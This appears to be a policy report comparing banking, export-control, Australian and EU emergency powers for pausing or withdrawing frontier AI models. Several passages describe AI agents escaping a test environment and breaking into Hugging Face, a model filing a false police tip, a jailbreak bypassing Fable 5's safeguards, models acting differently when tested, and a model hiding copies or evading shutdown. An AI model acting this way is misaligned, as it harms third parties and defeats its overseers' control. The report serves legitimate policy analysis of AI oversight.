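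The FCA also notes that an order can help a willing firm by letting it take steps that its obligations to others would otherwise make difficult. This would be useful with AI, because a developer that wants to pause a model may have contracts promising customers near-constant service. An order to pause it would probably give the developer a defence if they sued.

These powers all depend on licensing. A bank that ignores the FCA can lose its permission to operate, and it must answer the regulator's questions every year even when nothing is wrong. An AI developer needs no such permission to build or run a model in Britain, so a statute that copied section 55Y would also have to create a licensing relationship between developers and a regulator.

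### Three American designs

The US savings bank crisis of the 1980s was expensive partly because supervisors let failing lenders carry on. In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, a system in which falling capital forces regulators to intervene. Capital is roughly the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts. These are the levels for national banks in eCFR's *Capital measures and capital categories*:

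| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |

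The first three columns compare increasingly strict definitions of capital with the bank's assets, weighted by risk. The leverage ratio uses unweighted assets. A bank must pass every measure to be in one of the top two categories. It is in the lowest category, critically undercapitalised, if its tangible equity, which excludes assets such as goodwill, is 2% of total assets or less.

The consequences become more severe as a bank's capital shortfall grows. According to govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, an undercapitalised bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and the regulator generally has 60 days to decide on it. The bank cannot grow until the regulator accepts the plan. If a bank is significantly undercapitalised, the regulator must take at least one of several listed steps, such as forcing it to sell shares, cut risky activities or replace its managers.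 A critically undercapitalised bank normally goes into receivership or a similar process within 90 days.

None of this prevented the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in California, which counted as well capitalised until it failed. US rules let banks of its size ignore paper losses on many bonds when calculating their capital, and a timetable of 45 and 60 days is too slow for a run that takes two days. Numerical triggers are good at preventing regulators from ignoring a slow decline. The British test of "failing or likely to fail" works better for a sudden failure because it relies on judgement.

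Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers large financial companies whose ordinary bankruptcy would endanger the US economy. Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend action, usually together with two-thirds of the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The Treasury Secretary then decides, after consulting the president. If the company does not consent, the Secretary must petition a federal court in Washington in secret. The judge can review only whether the Secretary was arbitrary in finding that the company is a financial company and that it is in default or in danger of default. If the judge does not rule within 24 hours, the government wins automatically.

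The US government has never used Title II. Its one-day deadline for court review is attractive for AI because a court would see the evidence before the government took lasting control. But if a judge needed a second day to understand how a model had escaped, the government's request would already have been granted automatically. A better rule might let the government impose a short pause immediately, which would end unless a court approved it by the deadline.

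The third American power, the systemic risk exception, releases the FDIC from its duty to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. That duty often means losses for depositors with more than the insured limit of $250,000. The exception is available if following the rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. It requires the same two-thirds votes and a decision by the Treasury Secretary after consulting the president. On Sunday 12 March 2023, the authorities agreed to use it for Silicon Valley Bank and for Signature Bank in New York, and the FDIC covered every depositor. The FDIC later put the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at about $16 billion and recovered it through a charge on other banks.

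Several American bodies can agree over a weekend, at least when the harm is obvious and they all already know the subject. But their agreement also set a precedent. Bailey warned MPs that a blanket guarantee makes depositors less careful about where they put their money.

### The short-selling bans of 2008

In September 2008, days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, US regulators banned the short selling of shares in financial companies. A short seller borrows a share and sells it, hoping to buy it back at a lower price. The regulators believed that short sellers were driving down the share prices of sound banks. Most regulators abroad also banned or restricted short selling.

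Beber and Pagano (2011), in *Short-Selling Bans around the World*, tested whether such bans worked, using daily data on 16,491 shares in 30 countries from January 2008 to June 2009. Countries introduced and lifted their bans on different dates. Some banned short selling only in financial shares, some in all shares, and some not at all. The economists could therefore compare restricted shares with unrestricted ones during the same crisis.

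The study's main measure was the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which someone can buy and sell a share at the same moment. A wider spread makes trading more expensive. Full bans were associated with spreads 1.98 percentage points wider, and milder bans, which still let traders sell borrowed shares, with spreads 1.28 points wider. The average spread in the sample was 4.05%.

Spreads were rising everywhere during the panic, so part of this increase may not have been caused by the bans. In 12 countries that restricted only financial shares, Beber and Pagano removed the day-to-day changes that affected all shares. The effects fell to 0.46 points for full bans and 0.23 for milder ones. When they instead matched each banned share with a similar exempt one, using only the 50 days before and after a ban, the effects were about twice as large. The exact size is uncertain, but all the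 methods showed that the bans made trading more expensive.

The 2008 bans on short selling slowed the spread of bad news into prices. They also failed to hold prices up, except possibly in the United States, where the government announced a bank rescue plan at about the same time. By December 2008 Christopher Cox, the head of the US markets regulator, had concluded that the agency "would not do it again". Several European countries banned short selling again in March 2020.

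Rules that made short sellers disclose their positions worked better than the bans and did less harm. They had the opposite effect to the bans and were associated with spreads 0.65 points narrower. Shares are very different from AI models, but the reason the bans failed is relevant. They removed the traders who knew most about what was wrong, just as a general order against capable AI models would take tools away from security staff.

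### What could replace a capital ratio

Capital is a useful trigger because it is clearly linked to the harm. A bank whose capital equals 8% of its assets can lose 8% of those assets before its creditors lose anything. Accountants have shared rules for measuring capital, and auditors check the result. Even so, one exemption made the Californian bank's figures misleading.

Capability tests are an imperfect substitute because they measure what a model can do, while a minister needs to know whether anyone has lost control of it. GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities did not change when it left OpenAI's test environment. Rival models of similar ability would also cross a capability threshold at about the same time, so an order against one company would face the objection that defeated the Treasury over Bank Mellat. Scores vary with the time, tools and safeguards a model has during the test, and a model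 may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Testing can also cause the emergency, as it did when the agents taking a capability test broke into Hugging Face.

Incident counts measure harm more directly, but serious incidents are too rare to give a steady signal. Suppose ten developers each average two serious incidents a quarter, occurring at random, and five in a quarter triggers intervention. A given developer has about a 5% chance of reaching five by chance alone, so at least one of the ten would do so in about 42% of quarters. A developer whose true rate had doubled to four would stay below the trigger in 63% of quarters. The count also depends on how hard a company looks for incidents. Anthropic found its false police tip by searching its own logs, and a less careful developer would have reported nothing.

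Measuring a developer's control over its models might work better. A supervisor could order an unannounced drill and time how long the developer took to find and stop every copy of a model. If the standard were one hour and the developer needed ten days, as OpenAI did in July 2026, the supervisor would have grounds to intervene before harm occurred. The drill would be less informative about a model that was hiding copies of itself, and companies would learn to prepare for it. Its results could still support the early steps of an American-style ladder, such as requiring a plan or limiting new releases. The decision to shut a model down would have to rest on judgement, as the decision about SVB UK did.

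### Planning a shutdown in advance

The resolution plan is probably the most useful thing AI law could borrow from banking. Bailey credited advance preparation with helping the SVB UK sale succeed, and the fallback was ready because the Bank of England had chosen it before the run began. A plan does not require agreement on how dangerous a model is, and it helps whether a model has escaped, criminals have stolen it or its developer has gone bankrupt.

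A shutdown plan for a frontier model would need to cover at least:

- where every copy runs, including saved versions and models derived from it, and who can stop each one
- who has the authority to order a stop at 3am on a Sunday
- which customers provide essential services, and what they would use instead
- how to save the logs and weights for investigators
- what evidence would justify switching the model back on

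OpenAI's responders had to work out much of this during the incident. Writing the list beforehand would also expose problems in time to fix them, as the PRA did by making SVB UK a separate company.

Emergency plans for AI modelled on bank resolution plans might go unused, because officials may not trust a plan that nobody has tried. Switzerland had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse, but when the bank came close to failure in March 2023, the government instead used emergency legislation to push through a takeover by its rival UBS. Plans for AI would also go out of date faster than plans for banks, because developers change their models every few months. A company that writes its own plan could also treat it as a formality.

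Banks are also easier to stop than AI systems. SVB UK's payments ceased late on a Friday, so the authorities had two days when few businesses needed to pay wages. AI services have no such quiet period, and an agent can keep working through the weekend. A capable model, unlike a failing bank, might try to evade the people shutting it down, particularly if it could read their plan.

The biggest difference between a bank failure and an AI emergency is what happens to the service. HSBC could take over SVB UK's accounts because SVB UK lacked money and confidence, which HSBC could supply. If a competitor took over a dangerous model, the model would still be dangerous. An AI plan therefore has to move customers to an older version or another company's product. If a developer with 30% of the market went offline, its rivals would need about 43% more capacity to serve everyone, and they might not have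 enough chips.

These objections are good reasons not to rely on a plan alone and to keep its most sensitive parts away from the model, but they are weaker reasons not to have a plan. Supervision does not require a large team either. The PRA team responsible for SVB UK had seven people, and the equivalent of only half a full-time post was devoted exclusively to that bank. But those supervisors already had the right to ask for the bank's figures, and they knew whom to call on Friday morning.

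## The June 2026 United States order that took two AI models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a government licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest AI models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening. Lutnick used export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that the government had never before used this law to halt access to an AI model already in wide public use.

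### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

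On the Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that his researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Fortune (2026), Jassy also spoke to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

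Officials then had several calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The White House adviser David Sacks later said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Officials told Politico they had spent hours asking for the company's cooperation. A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security.

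Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21pm on Friday. It covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic employees in the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the company disabled both models for everyone.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his finding that Anthropic's engagement with the government had "yielded significant progress". Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back before Fable 5, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

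### The reasons given, and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter gave no evidence for the risk it named. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) describes the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's technique, but it was unclear what evidence officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

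Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and it found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

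These were Anthropic's own tests, and the company had an obvious interest in the result. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter, but they signed it two days after the order, before Anthropic had published the full results.

The dispute ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said that it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did.

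### How an "is informed" letter works

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues such letters under the Export Administration Regulations, which rest on the Export Control Reform Act 2018. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) describes them as usually covering specific items going to specific recipients or destinations. The department has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letters are private, and public rules often follow later.

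As an emergency power, the letter had these five parts:

| Part | The order of 12 June |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An "unacceptable risk" of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence in China, Russia and certain other countries |
| Who decides | The Commerce Department |
| Measure | A licence requirement, with a presumption that the department will refuse |
| Time limit | None ("until further notice") |
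| Review | An appeal inside the same department, and limited access to the courts |

The trigger comes from section 744.22 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations. It concerns a risk, and the regulation sets no standard for how sure the department must be, so an official could meet it on fairly thin evidence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) argues that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding a factual basis. But the firm found no precedent for using this trigger, which is tied to named countries, to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

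Lutnick also relied on section 4817 of the Act, which lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technology by informing a company that it needs a licence. The text on FindLaw limits this power to technology the government has identified through a process involving several departments and a public comment period. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), also requested the technical evidence and the criteria for lifting the order.

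Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. According to S&P Global (2026), he explained that "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". His answer covers the letter, but not how the two models met the separate identification requirement in section 4817.

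Other parts of the same regulations do involve several departments. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury votes on adding foreign companies to the export blacklist, under the rules in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. The committee can also decide to send an "is informed" letter instead of publishing a new listing. It has up to 30 days to vote, which would be far too slow in an emergency, but the same departments could confer by telephone quickly enough.

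The government does not have to warn a company before sending the letter. The company then has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review*. He must decide within "a reasonable time", and his decision is final. The order stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it. If Anthropic had appealed, it would have been asking Kessler, the Under Secretary, to overrule his boss, who had signed the letter.

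The courts offer less protection than usual. The US Code exempts export control decisions from the main provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets a judge strike down an arbitrary federal agency decision. A company could still argue that the order violated the Constitution or went beyond what Congress had authorised, but the government may show the judge classified evidence without showing it to the company.

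### Is answering a foreigner's prompt an export?

If Anthropic exports nothing when Fable 5 answers a question from someone in Paris, the regulations gave Lutnick no power to require a licence for that exchange.

Under the deemed export rule in US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. An engineer in California who gives controlled chip designs to a Russian colleague has, under this rule, exported them to Russia.

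The best argument against the order is that users receive only the model's answers, while the weights, which are the technology itself, stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown notes that they are still on the BIS website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 BIS rule distinguished actually revealing technology from only making access possible. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring some remote access under export control. The bill suggests that many legislators thought the power was missing, although legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

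The government's strongest argument is that Fable 5's answers can themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. If Fable 5 writes part of a controlled cyberweapon for someone abroad, that person has received controlled information, just as if an American engineer had emailed it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers this reading arguable and calls the government's legal framework plausible on its face.

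A second argument is that a foreign laboratory could use distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers, to gain some of the original's abilities without seeing the weights. The Harvard essay replies that the regulations already exclude a similar case. Object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, does not count as a deemed export, even though an expert can laboriously work backwards from it towards the source code.

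The argument about answers might justify controlling answers that help to build an attack tool, but not a translation or a recipe, and Lutnick's letter restricted both models entirely. To defend such a broad restriction, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers. The case against the order, at least as Lutnick wrote it, is therefore stronger.

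Congress has also barred the president from using sanctions to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. Section 4817 contains the same exception, although the Harvard essay treats export law as having no such limit. If a model's answers are informational materials, Lutnick could not have used section 4817 to control them.

The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company whose employees in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on the order.

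### Fast, but aimed at nationality

As an emergency response, the order was very quick. The government issued a binding order about a day after Jassy's warning, and both models were offline within hours. The government also knew which company to contact, and that company obeyed.

But the order restricted people by nationality, which has little to do with how dangerous their use of a model is. As worded, it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but barred a Canadian security researcher, or a foreign engineer at Anthropic trying to fix the bypass. The worldwide shutdown also cut off hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain, according to the MP Al Carns.

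A better order would have required Anthropic to block hacking-related requests more broadly, or send them to an older model, until it had a permanent fix. This resembles the eventual solution and would have left the rest of the service running. Export law lets the department require a licence but not impose a measure like this, so officials who wanted a technical repair had to restrict the whole product and negotiate. The order had no time limit and no published criteria for lifting it, which gave officials a great deal of bargaining power.

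Anthropic and several partners have proposed scoring bypasses on four criteria, which could also help a government decide when to act:

- how much ability the bypass gives an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could find it

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease of use, since it consisted mostly of asking the model to fix some code. An independent body would need to do the scoring, because Anthropic designed the scale with its own dispute in mind.

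### The case for acting on early intelligence

Nobody has publicly shown that Amazon's technique caused any harm. The administration's defenders can answer that a successful early intervention would have prevented any harm. Sacks said the bypass made a cyberweapon operable, and officials described the order as a last resort. An official told Axios that no other model on the market exceeded Mythos's abilities. If that was true, even a modest bypass was worrying, because it might have been the first step towards unlocking abilities that no other public model had.

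There were also reasons for secrecy. Publishing the technique would have taught it to attackers, and explaining a suspicion about a Chinese group might have exposed an intelligence source. A formal rule could also have taken months.

This defence is fairly convincing for the first few days but much weaker for the second week. By then, officials could have shown their evidence to a judge or to the House members, who had offered to meet in a classified setting. Withholding the details from Anthropic is particularly hard to justify, since the company needed them to repair the model.

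The order may also affect what companies tell the government. The White House had set up a voluntary scheme on 2 June for developers to share new models with officials up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the scheme. This threat may lead more developers to join, but Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make them less open about their models.

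### The earlier dispute with the Pentagon

Many people also doubted the government's motives, because the administration had already punished Anthropic that year. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told military contractors to stop doing business with the company and announced that he would label it a supply chain risk, a category meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

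In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the Pentagon's order, finding that officials had probably retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly (Duncan, *Judge Blocks Pentagon Order Branding Anthropic a National Security Risk*). In April, an appeals court in a parallel case refused to suspend Anthropic's label as a supply-chain risk (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

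On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats the retaliation as established, where before it had been considered only probable. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, partly based on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Days before the ban, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after he formally signed the designation, one of his officials told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin also held that the government should have heard Anthropic first, because the government had shown no urgency. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported that the government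 was expected to fight the ruling.

Lin's judgment does not cover the June order, which came from another department under another law. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes. The Commerce Department also lifted its controls within three weeks, and on 26 June another developer said it was limiting its own new models to trusted partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. But Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon, and officials did not order restrictions on any rival model.

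The public evidence does not establish the government's motive. Lin could examine motive in the Pentagon case because the government had to produce its record. Anthropic could have brought similar constitutional claims against the June order, but the exemption for export controls would probably have ruled out a claim that the decision was arbitrary. An independent check would also have helped a government with good evidence, since fewer people would have suspected a grudge.

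### Could the same letter have stopped the attack on Hugging Face?

An "is informed" letter would have been nearly useless against the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face a month later. The model behind most of the attack had no outside users, so requiring a licence for foreign access would not have stopped OpenAI's test. The trigger would also have been hard to meet, because nothing pointed to a foreign military intelligence service.

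The letter could have stopped OpenAI's foreign employees from working with the research model's weights. That might have slowed the tests, but it could also have removed some of the people trying to shut the agents down. Export law would have suited the situation better if the agents had been about to copy the weights to a server abroad, although a licence requirement puts a legal duty on the company and would not itself have blocked the transfer.

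The government could have used the letter indirectly, by threatening to cut off GPT-5.6 Sol's foreign customers unless OpenAI stopped its internal tests. The company would probably have given in. But the department would then have been using an export power to control domestic research, and it would still have needed to find a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

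## Powers already in force in Australia and the European Union

Australia and the European Union have laws that come closer to what a minister would need than the export order of June 2026, which would have been nearly useless against an internal test. In Australia, a minister can intervene when an incident threatens essential services, whether a flood, a criminal or an AI system caused it. In the EU, the European Commission can demand that a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) be changed or removed from the European market.

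### What an Australian minister must be satisfied of

Part 3A of Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* deals with serious incidents affecting critical infrastructure assets, such as power networks, hospitals, banks, ports and some data centres. The most senior official at the Department of Home Affairs, called the Secretary, applies to the minister, who must decide personally. The minister can act only if satisfied of four things:

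- An incident has occurred, is occurring or is imminent.
- It has had, is having or is likely to have an impact on at least one critical infrastructure asset.
- There is a material risk of serious damage to Australia's social or economic stability, its defence or its national security.
- No existing regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response.

The third condition does not apply if the incident relates to a declared national emergency.

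The word "satisfied" makes this a test of the minister's opinion, and the third condition requires only a risk. But the first two conditions concern what is happening or likely to happen. If the hypothetical alarm is real only about one time in twelve, the minister could not honestly be satisfied that a model was out of control. Treating the alarm as the incident would not help, because the minister would then have to think it likely that an asset would be harmed. The minister therefore probably could not use Part 3A, however bad the possible harm.

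If the four conditions hold, the minister can authorise three kinds of measure, each with further conditions.

| Measure | What else the minister must be satisfied of | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Information direction | Such directions are likely to help the response | The company hands over information |
| Action direction | The company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps; the direction is reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible | The company does, or stops doing, what the direction specifies |
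| Intervention request | The incident is a cyber security incident; an action direction would not be enough; those responsible for the asset are unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps; the request is reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible | The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency |

A company cannot refuse an information direction on the ground that the answer would incriminate it, but prosecutors generally cannot use the answer against it. An AI law could copy this, since a developer has good reason to keep quiet about its own mistakes during an incident.

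An action direction must match the text the minister approved, so officials cannot widen it later. Breaching a direction is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison for an individual, but a company faces a maximum fine of only about A$200,000. The Act also protects a company that obeys in good faith, and its contractors, from claims for damages. A cloud provider told to disconnect a customer would probably want that protection before it agreed.

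Because a company must be "unwilling or unable" before it can be given a direction, it can easily avoid one by starting to cooperate. That is usually a good outcome, but a minister may need hours to find out whether the company's steps are adequate, especially if the company doesn't yet know what its model has done.

### When the government's own staff step in

The prime minister and the defence minister must both agree to an intervention. ASD staff can then enter the premises, analyse computers, install software, delete programs, disconnect machines from the network and take them away. Police can use reasonable force against property to help the staff, but Part 3A does not authorise force against people.

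The minister cannot authorise offensive cyber action against whoever is responsible for the incident. If an AI agent attacked a Melbourne hospital from a server abroad, ASD could clean and disconnect the hospital's machines, but could not use Part 3A to break into the server.

The procedure could take only two or three hours if everyone involved can be reached by telephone. The minister must normally give the company 24 hours to comment on a draft action direction or a draft intervention, but can skip this if the delay would frustrate the response. When writing would take too long, the application, the authorisation and the direction can all be oral, but written records must follow within 48 hours.

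An authorisation lasts at most 20 days. The minister can issue another immediately afterwards, but must consider how many have already been issued. The minister must also revoke an authorisation that is no longer needed. The intelligence agencies' watchdog receives a copy of each authorisation, and the Secretary must report on the incident to a parliamentary committee if officials issue any directions or requests.

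Court review is weaker. The *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021*, which created Part 3A, excluded decisions made under that Part from the main statute Australians use to challenge government decisions. A company still has a constitutional right to ask the High Court to review a minister's decision, but it does not have the same statutory right to reasons.

### From cyber incidents to all serious incidents

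Part 3A originally covered only cyber security incidents. In 2024 Parliament extended it to all serious incidents, but still allowed ASD to intervene only in cyber incidents, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment*. The bill did not define "serious incident", so the phrase has its ordinary meaning.

The change matters for AI because the Act's definition of a cyber security incident is written for attacks by people or companies. It covers unauthorised access to computers, and access "by a person" is unauthorised if that person is not entitled to cause it. An AI agent is not a person in law. The government could argue that the company running the agent, which is a legal person, caused the access, but a court might not accept this if the agent had acted against the company's instructions. Since 2024 a minister has been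 able to give information and action directions without resolving whether an agent's access meets the definition, which now matters only for interventions.

The Department of Home Affairs' *Streamlining and Modernising the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026) proposes to remove the doubt. Access could still meet the definition if an automated system caused it. The definition would also cover an authorised AI system that became "materially uncontrolled" and caused cyber-related harm to an asset. The department does not want a general regime for AI incidents, so ordinary bugs, outages and model errors would stay outside the definition. The consultation closed on 31 July 2026, ten days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and the proposal is not yet law.

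There seems to be no public record of a minister using Part 3A, so nobody outside government knows whether the procedure is as fast in practice as it is on paper. The *Independent Review of the SOCI Act* (2026), which the academic Jill Slay conducted for the government, found that people saw the Act as a whole as too reactive and too slow. The Act's other main directions power, in Part 3, is slow because it requires an adverse security assessment of the company, an attempt to negotiate and usually 28 days' notice. The government is consulting on more flexible powers in Part 3, according to Thomsons' *Critical infrastructure security laws to be updated*.

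### How the EU's powers work

The EU's AI Act regulates the model itself. National authorities enforce most of the Act, but the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office (Orrick, 2024). The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

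Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The alert must give facts and reasons. An alert does not itself restrict the model, and the Commission can act without one.

The Commission can then request documents and information under Article 91. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 91*.

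Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can do so to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance if the documents are not enough. It can bring in outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

Article 93 contains the strongest measures. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a company to:

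- comply with its basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has led to "serious and substantiated concern" that the model poses a systemic risk across the EU
- limit the supply of the model in Europe, withdraw it or recall it

These requests are enforceable, because the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring one under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a German trade report, notes that the Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. But the EU has no equivalent of ASD. If a company defied the Commission, officials could fine it but could not use these articles to enter a data centre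 and disconnect the machines.

### "Serious and substantiated concern"

The AI Act does not define this phrase, and no court has interpreted it. A "concern" is weaker than a finding that harm will occur, but "substantiated" implies evidence that others could check. In practice, the standard probably resembles reasonable grounds to believe that a serious risk exists.

The kind of risk matters too. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the definition of systemic risk. The risk must come from a model's most powerful capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society can count as a significant impact. A model that could break into companies without human help would probably pose a systemic risk, but a chatbot that gave one person dangerous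 advice would not.

The phrase also requires the concern to arise from an Article 92 evaluation, so a victim's logs or a developer's own admission would not be enough by themselves to support an order to reduce a risk. This condition applies only to orders to reduce risk. The harsher power to withdraw or recall a model requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, the Commission could recall a model without evaluating it first. A company would surely argue that a recall without an evaluation is disproportionate when a milder order requires one.

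The concern may be hard to judge even with full access. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office still depends partly on developers' own definitions of safety and compliance. If a company decides what counts as a conclusive test, the Commission can end up arguing about the test while the model keeps running.

### How long the EU's steps would take

The Act sets no deadline for an evaluation or a decision. The main fixed period comes from an older EU product safety regulation, which gives a company at least ten working days to be heard before an authority acts, unless urgency makes that impossible. The regulation's procedural rights also protect AI developers, as the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* confirms. The other times in this table are rough estimates.

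| Step | Urgent case | Ordinary case |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | 1 to 2 days | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Consult the Board | 1 day | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Get access to the model | 1 to 2 days | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Evaluate it | 3 to 5 days | 4 to 8 weeks |
| Discuss remedies with the company | Skipped | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Hear the company | Afterwards | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Decide | 1 to 2 days | 1 to 2 weeks |
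| Total | 7 to 12 days | 13 to 25 weeks |

The urgent estimate assumes that the company cooperates and that the AI Office has staff available. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

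The discussion of remedies is optional, but it could produce the best result. If a company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A repair like Anthropic's new classifier, which settled the dispute over Fable 5 in June, could become a binding commitment while customers kept the rest of the service.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed, and what the Commission has done

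The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. Most of these rules will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models started on 2 August 2026 as planned, a year after the developers' duties took effect.

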